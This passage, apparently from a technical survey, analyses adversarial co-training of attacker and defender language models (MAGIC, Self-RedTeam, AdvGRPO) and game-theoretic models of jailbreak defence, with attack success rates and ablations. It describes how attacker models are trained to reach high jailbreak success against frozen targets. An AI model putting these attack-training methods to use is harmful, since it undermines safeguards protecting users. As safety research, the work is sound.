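MAGIC trains two separate networks. An ordinary chat model often refuses to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues first fine-tune the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning supplied by another model. Both players then learn with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each input, GRPO samples a group of outputs, four in MAGIC, and scores each by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The players alternate, starting with the defender, and each trains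 for 15 steps while the other is frozen. Neither has a KL penalty.

The classifier Qwen3Guard supplies the rewards. The defender gets 1 for a safe response and −1 for an unsafe one, plus or minus ½ depending on whether it was right to refuse. The attacker gets the negative of this, plus a bonus or penalty of ½ for format. These rewards satisfy the theorem's premise because a safe refusal always earns at least ½.

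They also let the attacker gain a point by changing the subject. The refusal part depends on the seed, so if the attacker turns a harmless seed into a harmful request, a defender that correctly refuses earns 0.5 instead of the 1.5 it would get for answering a harmless request. Self-RedTeam's reward for preserving intent discourages this, while MAGIC relies on an instruction to stay on topic.

MAGIC cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 70.1% to 19.8%, as judged by Qwen3Guard, compared with 44.2% for Self-RedTeam. This comparison does not isolate the effect of separate weights, because the two systems also differ in their judge, their algorithm and the attacker's preparation. After MAGIC training, the 14-billion-parameter model had an even lower attack success rate of 7.6%, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

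An ablation on the smaller model gives results less favorable to the game. XSTest, in the fourth column, is another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Training | Attacks that succeed | Harmless lookalikes answered | XSTest answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
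| Attacker without fine-tuning | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

Full MAGIC let through more WildJailbreak attacks than any other trained version, but it refused fewer harmless requests and kept its conversational ability. Training against a learning attacker seems to have helped this defender better tell harmful requests from harmless ones, though it did not make the defender harder to attack on this benchmark.

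The measured failure rate also depends on the judge. On 320 plain harmful requests, Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o gave the untrained model nearly the same failure rate, 25.0% and 25.6%. After MAGIC training, the rates were 1.9% and 13.4%. The defender may have learned to score well with the classifier that rewarded it, but this cannot fully explain the gap, because Self-RedTeam's model trained with a different classifier and showed a similar one (4.7% and 19.4%). Wen and colleagues attribute such differences to GPT-4o's finer scale.

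### Training the attacker first

An attacker that rarely succeeds has little to learn from. If each attack succeeds with probability 1% and the reward records only success or failure, 96% of groups of four attacks contain no success. All four rewards in such a group are equal, so the group contributes nothing to the gradient. The defender learns nothing from these groups either, because it wins every exchange in them.

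Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft found in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that the defender dominates when both models start untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. Their method, AdvGRPO, addresses this in two ways. GPT-4.1 scores each response from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the attacker's objective and how harmful and detailed it is, so failed attacks can still earn different rewards. The attacker also trains alone before the defender starts to learn.

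In this first stage, the target is a frozen GPT-4.1. A 14-billion-parameter attacker that could send up to five messages and adapt to each reply reached a success rate of 91.0% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, up from about 60% before training. Models whose safety training had been removed reached only 11.5% to 55%, so removing safety training is not enough to make a model a good attacker. The trained attacker also succeeded in 82% to 88.5% of HarmBench tests against three models it had not encountered in training.

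Co-training starts from an attacker trained on single messages and an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B defender. The two update in turn, switching every ten steps in the standard recipe. The defender's reward is 1 − A on harmful requests, where A is the score for attack success, and a helpfulness score on harmless ones. The attacker's reward is A plus a score for how coherent its prompt is and how closely it follows the objective and the assigned strategy. Under GRPO, the score with the largest spread would dominate, so the method normalises each score separately before adding them.

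The table compares results that each team reported for its own system on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender, before and after training.

| System | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | DAN attacks that succeed | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| MAGIC | 70.1% → 19.8% | 32.7% → 4.3% | 94.0% → 94.5% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 85.9% → 21.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

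The untrained model's scores differ by up to 16 points between papers, so small differences between the systems mean little. Within AdvGRPO, a stronger attacker produced a stronger defender. With a 7-billion-parameter attacker, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell only to 31.7%. The same paper's comparison includes AdvGame, an earlier system by Paulus and colleagues that trains two models on pairs of better and worse outputs. AdvGame had the lowest attack success rates on both attack collections, 8.5% and 10.3%, but it answered only 81.2% of XSTest prompts.

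Bullwinkel and colleagues also removed parts of the method, running each version three times. Without the attacker's head start, average WildJailbreak success rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, but its standard deviation across runs was 16.9 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Switching players after every step instead of every ten gave an average of 22.9%, close to the original 21.8%.

Over training, their attacker also settled on a narrow set of framings, and techniques that keep word choice random did not restore variety in its strategies. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this is why nearly a quarter of the DAN attacks still succeeded against the defender.

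### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Both safety theorems describe a defender at an equilibrium, so they apply to a trained model only if training reached one. Neither the schedules nor the results suggest that it did.

| | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | One, shared | Two | Two |
| Equilibrium named | Nash | Subgame-perfect | None |
| Schedule | Both roles in every step | 15 steps each in turn | 10 steps each in turn |
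| Attacker's preparation | None | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 |

None of the three methods trains the attacker to a best response before each change of the defence, and none computes a response term. Their schedules also do not make either player learn faster. If the defender leads, as it does across deployment, the attacker should learn faster. In MAGIC's equilibrium the attacker leads, so the defender should learn faster, but both players get the same number of steps. AdvGRPO gives the attacker a head start and so more training overall, but the extra training is against a different model from the one it later faces.

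Leaving out the response term would be harmless in a zero-sum game with a fully trained attacker. MAGIC is nearly zero-sum, because the format bonus stops varying once the attacker always uses the right format. AdvGRPO is not, because its attacker may give up some harm to write a more coherent prompt, so its defender's gradient would lack the response term even if the attacker had converged. Self-RedTeam's KL penalty has a similar effect.

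GRPO's normalisation also changes the game. It divides the defender's update on each prompt by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the defender answers safely with probability p and the reward is pass-or-fail, this standard deviation is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). In large groups, a prompt with p = 0.99 therefore gets about five times as much weight as one with p = 0.5, relative to the ordinary policy gradient. The attacker's update divides by a different quantity, the spread of rewards among its own attacks, so the two players no longer optimise exactly opposite objectives, even if their rewards add up to zero.

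The benchmark results are more direct evidence. A defender at Self-RedTeam's equilibrium would answer every prompt with a response that its reward model rates as safe. WildGuard supplied the training rewards and also scored the WildJailbreak test, where 37.2% of attacks still succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model. During training, the defender's rate of harmless responses had levelled off near 100%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training had approached the safe region, but that rate measures the defender only against the attacker it trained with.

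On 600 harmful seeds, with one rewrite per seed, MAGIC's attacker succeeded 58.0% of the time against an untrained Qwen defender, compared with 37.3% for an attacker with no attack training. Against MAGIC's own defender, the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time and the untrained one 10.5%. That difference is small enough to be chance, so training gave the attacker no measurable advantage against this defender. Other attacks did much better against it. AutoDAN-turbo, which builds up a library of strategies as it runs, succeeded on 54.7% of HarmBench requests. MAGIC's attacker was probably far from a best response, since it could have written any prompt that AutoDAN-turbo found.

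Wen and colleagues interpret the plateau in their training as an equilibrium. That inference is unsafe because, in the Go experiments described earlier, attackers also stopped improving while the defender still had serious weaknesses.

The tests of the finished defenders use fixed prompt collections and general-purpose attack programs. A new attacker trained by reinforcement learning against each frozen defender would be a stronger test. The defenders also often fail against attacks that span several turns. Liu and colleagues tested their trained Qwen models with X-Teaming, a program that plans such attacks, and it succeeded 62% to 80% of the time. In Wen and colleagues' version of this test, at least one of ten planned attacks on MAGIC succeeded for 85.4% of harmful requests, down from 94.9%. Both systems were trained on games with a single prompt and a single response, so even a true equilibrium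 of those games would not cover multi-turn attacks.

### The defender as leader in a conversation

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model a multi-turn conversation between an attacker and a defender. After the attacker's opening query, the defender responds first in each round and the attacker then chooses a follow-up, so they call the defender the leader. A successful jailbreak gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the defender −1, and every other outcome gives both 0.

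Prompts and responses alternate, so which player is the leader depends on where we say a round begins. Starting each round with a prompt would make the attacker the leader, as in MAGIC, but the game tree would be the same, so working backwards from the end would give the same solution. In that solution, the defender chooses its best move at each point in the conversation rather than committing to a set of weights before the conversation starts.

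Looking ahead matters in this model because redirecting a suspicious request to a safer topic avoids immediate harm but can let a follow-up succeed, whereas a refusal ends the attempt. However, the payoffs make refusal too attractive because the defender gets 0 for both a blocked conversation and a helpful one. Refusing everything is therefore an optimal policy.

The full tree of possible conversations is too large to search, so Han and Zhu define a local condition. Let v be 1 if the current conversation has produced a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, and let v̄ be the average success of nearby alternative prompts. The conversation is in a local ε-equilibrium if v = 0 and v̄ ≤ ε. Their "Purple Agent" tries to reach this state by simulating the attacker while the system is in use, without retraining the model. It grows a tree of related prompts, using a search method from robot motion planning,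 and blocks the dangerous regions it finds.

Averaging makes the condition weaker than the one for an ordinary equilibrium. If one nearby prompt in a hundred succeeds, v̄ is 0.01 and the condition holds with ε = 0.01, but an attacker who can try all hundred will still find the one that works. A condition on the most successful nearby prompt would rule this out but be much harder to check.

### When repeated repair is enough

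Developers can also keep repairing a system after deployment. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when repeated discovery and repair eventually protect the system. They assume that there are finitely many attacks, N, and that testing in every round finds each unresolved attack with probability at least ε, whatever happened in earlier rounds. They also assume that every attack found is repaired by the next round and that later updates never undo a repair.

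An unresolved attack then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. Adding up over all attacks, the probability that any remain is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ, so

t ≥ log(N/δ)/ε

rounds are enough to remove them all with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million attacks, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1,843 rounds.

The logarithm makes the result look more favourable than it is. If testing finds at most m attacks per round, it cannot give every one of N unresolved attacks more than an m/N chance of discovery. With one discovery per round and a million attacks, ε is at most one in a million, and the bound rises to about 18 million rounds. Repairs that also block related attacks can greatly reduce the number of rounds, and Majumdar and Chavan extend their analysis to such repairs.

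They also allow the set of attacks to grow, as it does when a model accepts longer inputs. If each attack keeps some fixed chance of discovery once it becomes possible, the defence eventually covers it with probability 1, though at every moment there may be others it does not yet cover. For example, a defence that covers attacks 1 to t in round t eventually stops any given attack but is never complete.

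The assumptions imply two ways co-training can fail. First, an attacker that settles on a few framings, as AdvGRPO's did, may stop finding other attacks, which violates the discovery assumption. Second, updating a network's weights can undo earlier protection. Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that further fine-tuning can disrupt a model's safety training, and a defender that cycles through old strategies would lose its repairs in the same way.

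The paper's Stackelberg game follows the deployment order, but the leader commits to a budget instead of a policy. The defender decides how much to spend on finding vulnerabilities before attackers do and on repairing the system after a compromise. The attacker then decides how hard to search. Majumdar and Chavan derive the minimum spending that deters attack, and show that the defender's best choice may be to fund both activities, only one, or neither. In their numerical experiments, faster repair could shorten compromises without making them less likely.
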